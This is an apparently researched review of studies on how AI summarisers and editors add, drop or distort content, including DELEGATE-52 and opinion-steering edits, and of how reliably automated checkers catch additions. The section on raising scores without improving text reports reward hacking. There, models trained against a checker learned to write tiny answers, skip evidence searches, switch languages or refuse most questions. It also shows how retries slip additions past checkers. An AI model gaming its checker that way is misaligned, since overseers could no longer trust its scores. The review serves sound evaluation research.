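The EBU was still relying on the study in July 2026, when it used an event in Geneva to call for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news. By then more people were using assistants for news. The EBU (2025) cited a Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of online news consumers did so. The next year's survey put the use of chatbots for news at 10%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

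### Scientific papers and patients' records

In summaries of research, the rate depends heavily on what counts as an addition. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries of medical abstracts drew a broad conclusion, but 20 of the abstracts already did so. The model must therefore have introduced the generalisation in at least 45 summaries. The same subtraction gives at least 26 for DeepSeek and at least 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

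A reader who looks only for invented names, dates or figures will miss these additions, as well as the dropped hedges that Belem and colleagues found to be common. A rate near 1% per sentence is therefore plausible for invented details, but not if every slightly strengthened claim is counted.

The clinical evidence separates additions from omissions more clearly. In the review that Lin and colleagues cite, clinicians found 5 unsupported statements and 46 omissions in 147 chart summaries, so at most 3.4% of the summaries contained an unsupported statement that they noticed. They may have missed others, since confirming that a statement has no support can mean searching the entire chart. Williams's summaries of clinical trials, which he scored by hand, did much worse on unsupported claims, so the low rate for charts may not apply to other medical writing.

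These rates also need to be compared with doctors' own work before they are treated as a reason to reject AI summaries, since Fox and colleagues found material discrepancies in clinicians' notes too. Still, a low rate can produce many errors when a system writes many summaries. At the rates in the chart review, a hospital that generated 1,000 summaries a week would have about 34 unsupported statements and 310 omissions to find.

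## How far AI rewriting and repeated editing change a text

AI models can change the content of a text when they edit it, although editing looks safer than summarising. The author has already decided on the content, the output should be about as long as the input, and the instruction is often to keep the meaning. In tests on student essays, social media posts and working documents, the amount of change depended heavily on the instruction and on how researchers measured it.

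### Essays revised by students and by models

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote a first draft, received an expert's comments and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' second drafts.

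They measured the changes with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar content usually have similar embeddings. On a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, each essay was a point and each revision was an arrow. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards a part of the plot that contained no student's essay.

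The paper reports large shifts even for "minimal" edits, which it describes as making only necessary corrections. But the prompt in its appendix reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites a complete rewrite. The prompt closest to light editing was "Revise this essay for grammar", and without the expert's comments it moved the essays much less:

| Prompt | Average shift, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average shift, GPT-5 mini |
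|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar, without comments | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| "Minimal" rewrite, without comments | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| "Minimal" rewrite, with comments | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Expand the essay, with comments | 0.354 | 0.383 |

The "minimal" rewrites shifted the essays nearly as far as rewrites meant to expand them. Measured with a second type of embedding, adding the expert's comments to the grammar prompt roughly tripled the shift, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the models were probably acting on them. The paper's claim that grammar edits significantly alter meaning refers to this combination of grammar prompt and comments. Someone who asks only for grammar corrections can expect much smaller changes.

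Individual edits could still seriously change a text's meaning. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready". When asked to revise the grammar, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that tension over the cars would last until production costs fell. Nothing in the draft supports the reversed comparison or the claim about costs, and the revised paragraph no longer makes sense as an argument.

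The models also made the essays less personal. Under the "minimal" prompt, they used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. Much of what they cut was probably first-person experience, since the paper's examples show them removing anecdotes and colloquial remarks.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. Those who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those who wrote alone. But participants chose how much to use the model, and people without strong opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them.

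### What a shift in an embedding shows

A rewrite can shift a text's embedding a lot without adding information, because wording, tone, emphasis and omissions all affect the embedding. If a model gives every essay the same formal style, the essays' embeddings will probably move in the same direction even if every claim survives.

A small shift doesn't rule out an addition either. Consider two edits of "On Monday high winds kept the boats in port":

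| Edit | Likely shift | Adds information? |
|---|---|---|
| Because of Monday's strong winds, no boat could leave the harbour. | larger | no |
| On Monday high winds kept nine boats in port. | smaller | yes |

The first edit replaces most of the words but keeps the meaning, while the second inserts one word, an invented number. A checker that rejected edits by the size of the embedding shift could easily reject the first instead of the second. Embeddings are more useful for comparing many revisions at once, to flag where someone should look more closely.

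Results can also depend on which embedding a researcher picks. Wang and Spitz (2025), in *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, rephrased 819 paragraphs, most of them written before 2010, with four commercial writing assistants and six language models. The paragraphs came from eight kinds of text, including news, speeches, manuals and academic papers. The researchers accepted every suggestion the writing assistants made, and gave the language models plain requests to rephrase. They then calculated the similarity between each original and its new version with two embedding models, SBERT and ALBERT, where 1 means no measured difference:

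| Tool | Similarity, SBERT | Similarity, ALBERT | Change in total vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | 0.987 | 0.995 | −0.7% |
| Rephrase | 0.892 | 0.964 | +0.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.942 | 0.985 | −2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.913 | 0.978 | +4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.973 | −18.4% |

On average, the language models changed the paragraphs more than the writing assistants did when measured with SBERT, but hardly any tool changed them much when measured with ALBERT. However, the writing assistant Rephrase changed the text more than the language model GPT-4o mini did by both measures. Grammarly kept by far the most of the original vocabulary.

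Wang and Spitz asked the language models only to rephrase the paragraphs, but all of them shortened the text, and Aya-23, an open model, shortened it by 24.8%. The researchers suspect that the models learned to summarise during training and did so here too. Some of the cut words must have been padding, but a paragraph that loses a quarter of its length has probably lost some content too. The study did not check individual claims, so it can't show how many additions the tools made.

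### Polished posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, mainly at the Hasso Plattner Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether models push the opinions in a text in a consistent direction (*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, 2026). They used nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families and 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and feminism.

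The models turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post for eight topics and improved an existing Twitter post for six (abortion was in both sets). They had a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". The request was then to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. Each model answered each request five times.

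A program scored the opinion in every post, before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour):

1. An embedding model converts the post into numbers.
2. The program compares these with the average embedding of human-written texts in favour and the average of those against.
3. It converts the two similarities into a score between 0 and 1.
4. It repeats this with four other embedding models and averages the five scores, giving the more accurate ones more weight.

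This method put 87% of the human-written Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the edited post's score minus the original post's score. An editor that kept the author's opinion would have an average bias close to zero.

Gemma 3 12B had a clear bias on all six Twitter topics. It moved posts towards "in favour" on five of them and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. The other models had broadly similar biases, with a few exceptions on particular topics.

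The main analysis leaves out posts that crossed from one side to the other, because an author would be unlikely to publish a post with the opposite opinion. Under a restriction on additions, these are the worst failures. Tsirtsis and colleagues list their frequency separately:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
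|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model in the study, reversed the stance of far fewer posts than Gemma did, but it still reversed nearly one in five posts against feminism.

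Some reversals come from missed sarcasm. One post mocked a United Nations warning with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B rewrote it as a post that cited "new research" on thinning Arctic ice and ended with a hashtag for climate action. The model added the research, and the new hashtag expressed a view the author had ridiculed. In another case, Llama 3.1 8B replaced a hashtag that called abortion murder with "#ProChoice".

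The percentages are less certain than these examples because no human judges scored the edited posts. Random scoring errors can't easily explain a reversal rate of 61% in one direction and 0.4% in the other. A systematic error might explain part of the gap, for example if cheerful wording resembles the wording of posts in favour. In one of the atheism examples, somebody joked about being afraid of becoming a vicar, and Gemma 3 27B added a request for prayers. The score moved further against atheism, from 0.23 to 0.06, but the original post hardly expressed an opinion. The editing requests may also have encouraged embellishment, since it is hard to make a post more engaging without changing its tone.

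Tsirtsis and colleagues then measured the models' stated opinions by having them complete a statement that began "Regarding [topic], I believe that". Across pairs of models and topics, the score of these statements had a correlation of 0.41 with the bias in editing, so it accounts for about 17% of the variation in that bias (0.41²). A model's stated opinion is therefore a poor predictor of how it will edit. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their edits shifted posts against it.

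### How a small bias accumulates

The study also includes a simple mathematical model of an editor:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here x is the opinion in the author's draft and f(x) is the opinion in the edited post. The number ν is the opinion that the editor treats as neutral, and m is the weight given to the author's opinion. If m were 1, the editor would leave the opinion unchanged.

Suppose an edit gives the author's original position a weight of m = 0.9 and the editor's position, ν = 0.7, the remaining 0.1. A post at 0.4, slightly against, becomes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.43, and a post at 0.6 becomes 0.61. The gap between the two authors shrinks from 0.20 to 0.18, so the edit removes some of the disagreement they expressed. It also moves both posts towards the editor's 0.7, which adds something neither author expressed.

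A change of 0.03 is too small for most authors to notice, but it accumulates if they use the editor repeatedly. After k edits the opinion is ν + mᵏ(x − ν). The post that started at 0.4 passes the midpoint on the fourth edit, at 0.503, and reaches 0.595 on the tenth. Real edits are less regular. Llama 3.1 8B moved one mildly feminist post from 0.70 to 0.97 in a single step.

Opinions can also drift when each post is edited only once, because people read one another's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues add the editor to a standard model of social influence. At each step, a person's opinion becomes a mixture of their initial opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they see in other people's edited posts, with weight 1 − λ. A high λ describes stubborn people.

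If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually moves by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × (1 − m)(ν − average starting opinion).

The part after the multiplication sign is the average effect of a single edit, and the fraction is the amplification. With m = 0.9, ν = 0.7 and a starting average of 0.4, a single edit moves opinion by 0.03. The network then produces these results:

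| Stubbornness, λ | Amplification | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.54 |

Among the least stubborn people, an editor with a barely visible bias shifts the average opinion from slightly against to slightly in favour. Without the editor, it would have stayed at 0.4.

The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using a version of f estimated from Gemma's actual edits. When 60% of users had Gemma edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. The simulated users publish every edit they receive. Real authors may reject edits they dislike, and events and other media also affect their opinions. LinkedIn has withdrawn the post-improvement feature that was the study's main example.

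### Edits that should cancel out

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) test edits that can be undone, which avoids having to score opinions or judge essay revisions that have no single correct answer. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and sheet music. It contains 310 sets of real documents, each with five to ten pairs of editing tasks.

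In one pair of edits, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in order of date. A perfect editor would end with the original accounts, so the benchmark is a good test of restructuring without adding or losing information. The two edits run in separate sessions, so the model can't look back at the original. If an edit would normally destroy information, such as the order of the sections, the instructions tell the model to record that information in an extra file.

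For each field, the researchers wrote a program that converts a document into a structured list and compares it with the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score.

Nineteen models each worked through ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The last column shows what would have remained if every round trip had lost the same share as the first:

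| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | under 1% |

The best three models lost an average of 25%, and all 19 lost an average of about 50%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models leaving at least 98% intact, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready to work unsupervised. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on code and highly structured text than on ordinary prose. The paper links this to training, since software can automatically test whether code works but can't do the same for most other documents.

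#### Why the losses slow down

All four models kept more of their documents than a constant rate of loss would have left (for Gemini, 0.968¹⁰ = 0.72).

Laban and colleagues expect that ten different tasks would have caused larger losses than they reported. Most sets had fewer than ten pairs of tasks, so some tasks came up twice, and an edit that leaves a document intact once apparently tends to do so again. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single pair ten times, it finished with 87% of the document, compared with 67% for varied tasks on the same kind of documents.

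Another reason is that some documents are much more fragile than others. Suppose half of them never lose anything and the other half lose 6.4% in every round trip. The average loss in the first round trip is 3.2%, the same as Gemini's. After ten round trips, the fragile half is at 52% and the average is 76%, compared with 72% if every document lost 3.2% each time.

Losses also came mostly in large drops. The researchers counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lost at least ten points, and these failures caused more than 80% of the total damage for every model. Gemini had one in 6.5% of its first round trips, and 38% of its runs had at least one by the end. Its damage was therefore concentrated in a minority of documents. Several clean edits in a row give a reviewer little assurance about the next one.

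Longer documents, irrelevant files in the prompt and more interactions all made the damage worse. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from its prompt raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Over 100 interactions its score fell to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Giving it tools to run code and edit files slightly lowered its score after 20 interactions, to 68.3%. The tools might have let it change one line without retyping the rest, but they were basic, and the model still wrote out whole files about half the time.

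#### Loss and alteration in one score

The score falls whether a model deletes an ingredient or changes its quantity, so a score of 75% does not mean that a quarter of the document consists of additions. Laban and colleagues separate deletions from changes by counting items. Suppose a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and scores 0.7. The missing ingredient accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 lost, and the remaining 0.2 counts as corruption, meaning content that is present but wrong.

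Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for the weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The better models did less damage overall, but a larger share of it broke the restriction on adding information. Such damage is also harder to spot than deletion, which visibly shortens a document.

Even corruption measures more than additions. If a model drops butter from a list of ten ingredients and adds cream, the list still has ten ingredients, so the whole loss counts as corruption even though part of it is an omission. Reordered items and broken formatting can count as corruption too.

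The score can also overstate how well a model edits, because a poor edit that is easy to undo scores well. In about one step in six, the models carried out only part of the instruction. The benchmark compares only the start and end of each round trip, so it can't show which of the two steps caused an error.

#### Why general similarity measures miss the damage

Writing 52 comparison programs took a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general measure could have replaced them. They compared the programs' scores on 9,851 results with scores from word overlap, several embeddings and language models acting as judges. The best alternative, GPT-5.4 as a judge, had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores.

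Many of these cases were easy because the damaged document was obviously too short or too long. Among documents within 20% of the original length, the judge's correlation fell to 0.47, and those of the other measures were between 0.28 and 0.43. Word overlap penalised harmless rewording too heavily. Embeddings and judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors.

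This finding supports the doubts about embeddings in the essay and rephrasing studies. A similarity of 0.99 between an original and its edited version is weak evidence that the figures, names and quantities are still right.

### From a stress test to ordinary use

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published a clarification by the same authors, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long tasks with little human checking, not a measure of whether users get what they want. It puts the loss at roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the range of the five best, and at under 1% for Python. It adds that commercial products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such products, and the note contains no measurements of how much these safeguards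 help.

The models in the benchmark are also no longer current. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 over sixteen months. If progress has continued at a similar rate, today's best models should score well above 80.9%. Failures may become rarer without changing in kind, since stronger models still made large errors, but later and in fewer documents.

When a text is edited repeatedly, a check for added information has to compare each new version with the original, or at least with the last version that a person approved. If every edit is faithful, the source entails the second version and the second entails the third, so the source entails the third. But one addition breaks this chain. Suppose the first edit changes "high winds" to "a storm", and the second changes "a storm kept the boats in port" to "the boats stayed in port because of a storm". A checker that compares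 the third version only with the second will find nothing wrong, because the second already mentions a storm.

*RevGuard* (2026) proposes a way to fix that reference point. Before an AI agent edits a document, the system turns the user's request into a contract that specifies the exact version to edit, the parts the agent may change, how much it may change and the passages it must keep word for word. One language model drafts the contract, another reviews it and ordinary software produces the final version. For the ferry report, a contract might let the agent reword the sentence about the winds but require it to leave "1,200 tickets" and "900 on Sunday" unchanged.

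A rule like this would stop many of the errors in DELEGATE-52, where a model damages parts of a document it had no reason to alter. It offers less protection inside the passage the agent is allowed to rewrite, where "high winds" could still become "a storm". The evidence for *RevGuard* is incomplete, because one of its main tests was inconclusive and a repaired version has had only limited testing.

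## How reliably checkers catch additions

Checkers catch most additions, but not reliably enough to enforce the restriction on their own. On the largest shared benchmark, one of the best systems caught 77% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 18% of supported ones. Some checkers do much worse when the changed claim is in a polished rewrite.

### Scores on shared benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, it tests whether the document logically supports a statement, which is close to the test of entailment. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

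balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims approved + share of unsupported claims rejected)

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. In the largest of the datasets, 15,102 of 16,371 claims are supported, so a program that approved everything would be right 92% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

The best published scores are just under 80%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.5% on all 29,320 test claims for a system that combines the answers of up to three models. This matches the best single model, nimble-v4-max, which has 27 billion parameters. Progress on this benchmark has been slow, since *HalluGuard* (2025) already listed a general-purpose open model at 77.6%.

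Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, also tested its three models separately on a sample of 2,992 claims. Two are fast, cheap models that return a probability instead of text, and the third is a frontier model:

| Checker | Supported claims approved | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| First fast model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
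| Second fast model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The scores in the last column are too close to rank with confidence, but the fast models approved about a third of the unsupported claims, compared with about a fifth for the frontier model.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found a similar difference on 495 claims. Jev, another fast model, had a balanced accuracy of 73.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had 73.8%. But Jev approved 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, compared with 28 for Astra, and false approvals are the mistakes that matter most for enforcing the restriction. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra $8.93, so a developer has to decide whether the extra protection is worth the price. Astra might have done better with a different prompt, since this one told it not to write out any reasoning.

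The performance of small trained checkers drops more on unfamiliar or complicated material than that of large general-purpose models. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck, a checker with 7 billion parameters, with OpenAI's o1, given nine worked examples. On claims from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck's F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was 82.0, and o1's was 85.4. On CoverBench, which requires more complex reasoning, the scores were 59.3 and 75.1. Training can narrow this gap. Adding 25,200 artificial examples that required several steps of reasoning to another small checker's training data raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0.

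The gap was wider still on VeriGray, a set of 2,044 summary sentences from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 caught 71% of the unfaithful sentences and had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. MiniCheck caught 26% and scored 60.8%. The documents came from *FaithBench*, a deliberately difficult collection on which the checkers of 2024 scored close to 50%. By May 2025, the best score there was 68.8%, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. VeriGray's score leaves out the most debatable sentences, so GPT-5's 82.5% isn't a direct measure of progress.

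Even within LLM-AggreFact, the leading systems score about 60% on expert questions and about 90% on steps of reasoning. A developer therefore needs to test a checker on the kind of document it will be used on.

### One changed word in a polished passage

After a heavy edit, a checker may have to find one changed word in a passage where almost every sentence is new. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether the new wording makes the change easier to miss.

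Kaliutau took 80 short passages on different topics and made one change in each. Forty changes affected modality, meaning whether something is possible, likely or necessary. Another 29 affected frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams". The other 11 affected precision, as when "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent". A value of 1.49 percent could fit the original statement but would make the new one false. The original therefore does not entail the new statement, and by that standard the edit adds information.

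Four models then judged whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original. They did so under three conditions:

1. The passage contained only the planted change.
2. Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the four judges, had reworded the rest of the passage but copied the changed sentence exactly.
3. The passage was the same rewrite, but the judge also received a short checklist. It listed factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causes, and told the judge to reject any change in certainty even if the gist was the same.

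The correct verdict was always to reject the passage. These are the false approvals, out of the usable verdicts:

| Judge | Planted change only | Inside a rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

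Kaliutau compared topics for which a judge had given a usable verdict under both conditions. Rewriting the rest of the passage raised every judge's false approvals. DeepSeek's rose most, by 60.0 percentage points, and GLM's least, by 23.3, while Gemma's rose by 35.1 and Qwen's by 34.2. No judge approved a planted change on its own but rejected it inside a rewrite. The checklist cut false approvals by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM.

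Some judges identified the change and approved it anyway. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the edit replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected this edit when it appeared alone but approved it inside the rewrite, on the grounds that the "minor" shift did not alter the overall meaning. It rejected the same rewrite when given the checklist, which apparently made it apply a stricter standard. Gemma may have missed the change more often, since none of its explanations for 61 false approvals contained both the old word and the new one.

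A review of 24 of the rewrites found that 20 may have changed the meaning in other ways. These changes gave the judges more reasons to reject the rewrites, so they can't easily explain why approvals rose. But they may explain part of the checklist's success, because a judge could have rejected a rewrite for one of these other changes. Because of missing verdicts and failed controls, only three of the eight comparisons met the study's own standards, although the missing verdicts could not have reversed any of the results.

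A larger gap is that the judges never saw a faithful rewrite. The passage they were supposed to approve was the original with a new heading. A judge using the checklist could therefore have scored perfectly by rejecting every rewrite, so the study can't show how many good rewrites the checklist would block. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was a new heading, compared with 4 of 78 without it.

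Asking a model whether a polished text "preserves the meaning" is therefore a poor test, as the high scores that judges gave damaged documents in DELEGATE-52 also suggested. It should be safer to compare each rewritten sentence with its source and ask specifically whether the certainty, quantity, scope or cause has changed. An editor could also correct the content first and polish the style in a separate pass, so that stylistic changes don't hide a changed "may".

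### Errors in the answer keys

Some apparent checker mistakes are actually mistakes in the benchmarks' human labels. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They looked for cases where a model disagreed with the label and gave a convincing reason, then examined 344 of them by hand. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the collection) and another 159 that were debatable (9.1%). After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the debatable examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth.

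Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had people settle disagreements between models and labels. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the summaries in two older collections, QAGS-C and SummEval. Whenever the two models and the label did not all agree, the case became a candidate for review. Two of the researchers independently judged all 41 such cases from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. The models' ordinary accuracy rose with the new labels:

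| Model | QAGS-C, before and after | SummEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% → 90.2% | 88.7% → 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% → 96.2% | 86.9% → 90.7% |

When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases from QAGS-C and 87% from SummEval.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them, and the models' own verdicts counted as votes when the reviewers couldn't agree. The SummEval figures also assume that the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the first 100. Nobody reviewed cases where the label and both models agreed, so any errors they shared remain in the results.

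The labels miss some unfaithful content and wrongly flag some faithful content. Atasoy and colleagues' review increased the share of SummEval summaries marked as unfaithful from 18.4% to 20.5%. On a set of news summaries, Seo and colleagues' corrections and removals cut the number of claims marked unsupported from 47 to 21. Labels for whole summaries can be especially lenient. In one of the four collections in Zhang and colleagues' study of averaging, 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful contained a sentence that all five judging models flagged.

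Bad labels could lower even a perfect checker's score. Suppose 6.7% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and another 9.1% are so debatable that a perfect checker matches only half of them. If these cases are spread evenly, the checker would score roughly 100 − 6.7 − 4.6 = 88.7%. The best real score on LLM-AggreFact is about nine points lower. The true ceiling could be higher or lower than this estimate, because Seo and colleagues' collection was not a random sample of the benchmarks.

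### When careful people disagree

Correcting the labels can't settle every case. One document in Ding and colleagues' study reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans will think the two statements mean the same thing, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but other readers would have to look this up.

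Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate category, for statements that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. About 9% of the sentences they examined were in this category, and 15% were unfaithful. Under the restriction, these sentences are additions unless the outside knowledge counts as the meaning of a word, which is hard to decide in the case of the green jacket.

Checkers also disagree when wording is ambiguous. One summary stated that a chemical plant had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document dates the protests to 2007 but not the move, so the sentence is faithful only if "in 2007" applies to the protests alone. People may also disagree about rounding, such as whether a source that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000.

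Models also agree less on debatable cases. In Seo and colleagues' collection, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the debatable ones. A developer can settle some questions in advance, for example by permitting rounding and banning all added facts about places and people. A sentence with two readings needs rewriting so that only the supported one remains.

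In Ding and colleagues' tests, models mostly classed sentences that depended on outside knowledge as faithful. A checker may therefore approve "Calais is in France" when the source doesn't say so, because it has learned the same fact as the writer. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested this with documents altered to contradict well-known facts. In 3.1% of cases, GPT-4o-mini rated a true but unsupported summary above one that matched the altered document. With accurate documents, it preferred the unsupported summary only 0.2% of the time.

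### Raising the score without improving the text

Ramprasad and Wallace also raised summaries' scores on most of the automatic measures they tested by appending sentences with no real content. On several measures, this padding raised scores more than switching to a model that wrote more faithful summaries. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed. Requiring every sentence to pass removes much of the benefit of padding.

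Training a writer to please a checker creates a stronger incentive. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages. Its reward was the share of its sentences that a version of MiniCheck found supported. They also tried two common safeguards, a penalty for drifting away from the original model and a penalty for copying:

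| Training | Sentences supported | Text copied | Average length | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The restriction allows copying, so the score of 98.9% may reflect a real fall in additions. But the answers became much less useful. The penalty for copying led the model to refuse most questions rather than learn to paraphrase more accurately.

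Pham and colleagues' remedy rewards a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it adds information not in the question, and the passages support it. They tested this on 20 combinations of models and datasets. In the median case, the unsupported share of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. They measured both changes with checkers not used in training.

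In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check a smaller model's answers to medical questions during training, and the smaller model learned one shortcut after another. It first learned to write very short answers. Asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, it replied "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker counted this as one claim and approved it. When the researchers discouraged short answers, the model began to skip its searches for evidence, and later it switched out of English, a case the checker's instructions did not cover.

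A system can get additions past a checker by retrying, even without training. Suppose a pipeline generates new drafts until one passes, every draft contains an addition, and the checker has a 20% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five drafts passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Limiting retries would reduce this risk, as would using a different checker for the final draft.

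### Why most alarms can be false

Additions are rare in good output, so even an accurate checker can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences contain additions. A checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an addition | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Adds nothing | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

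Only 16 of the 114 alarms, about one in seven, are real. This checker's balanced accuracy is (80 + 90) / 2 = 85%, which is higher than any average score on LLM-AggreFact. With GauntletScore's average rates on that benchmark, the same 1,000 sentences would produce about 15 real alarms and 177 false ones, so about one alarm in 13 would be real.

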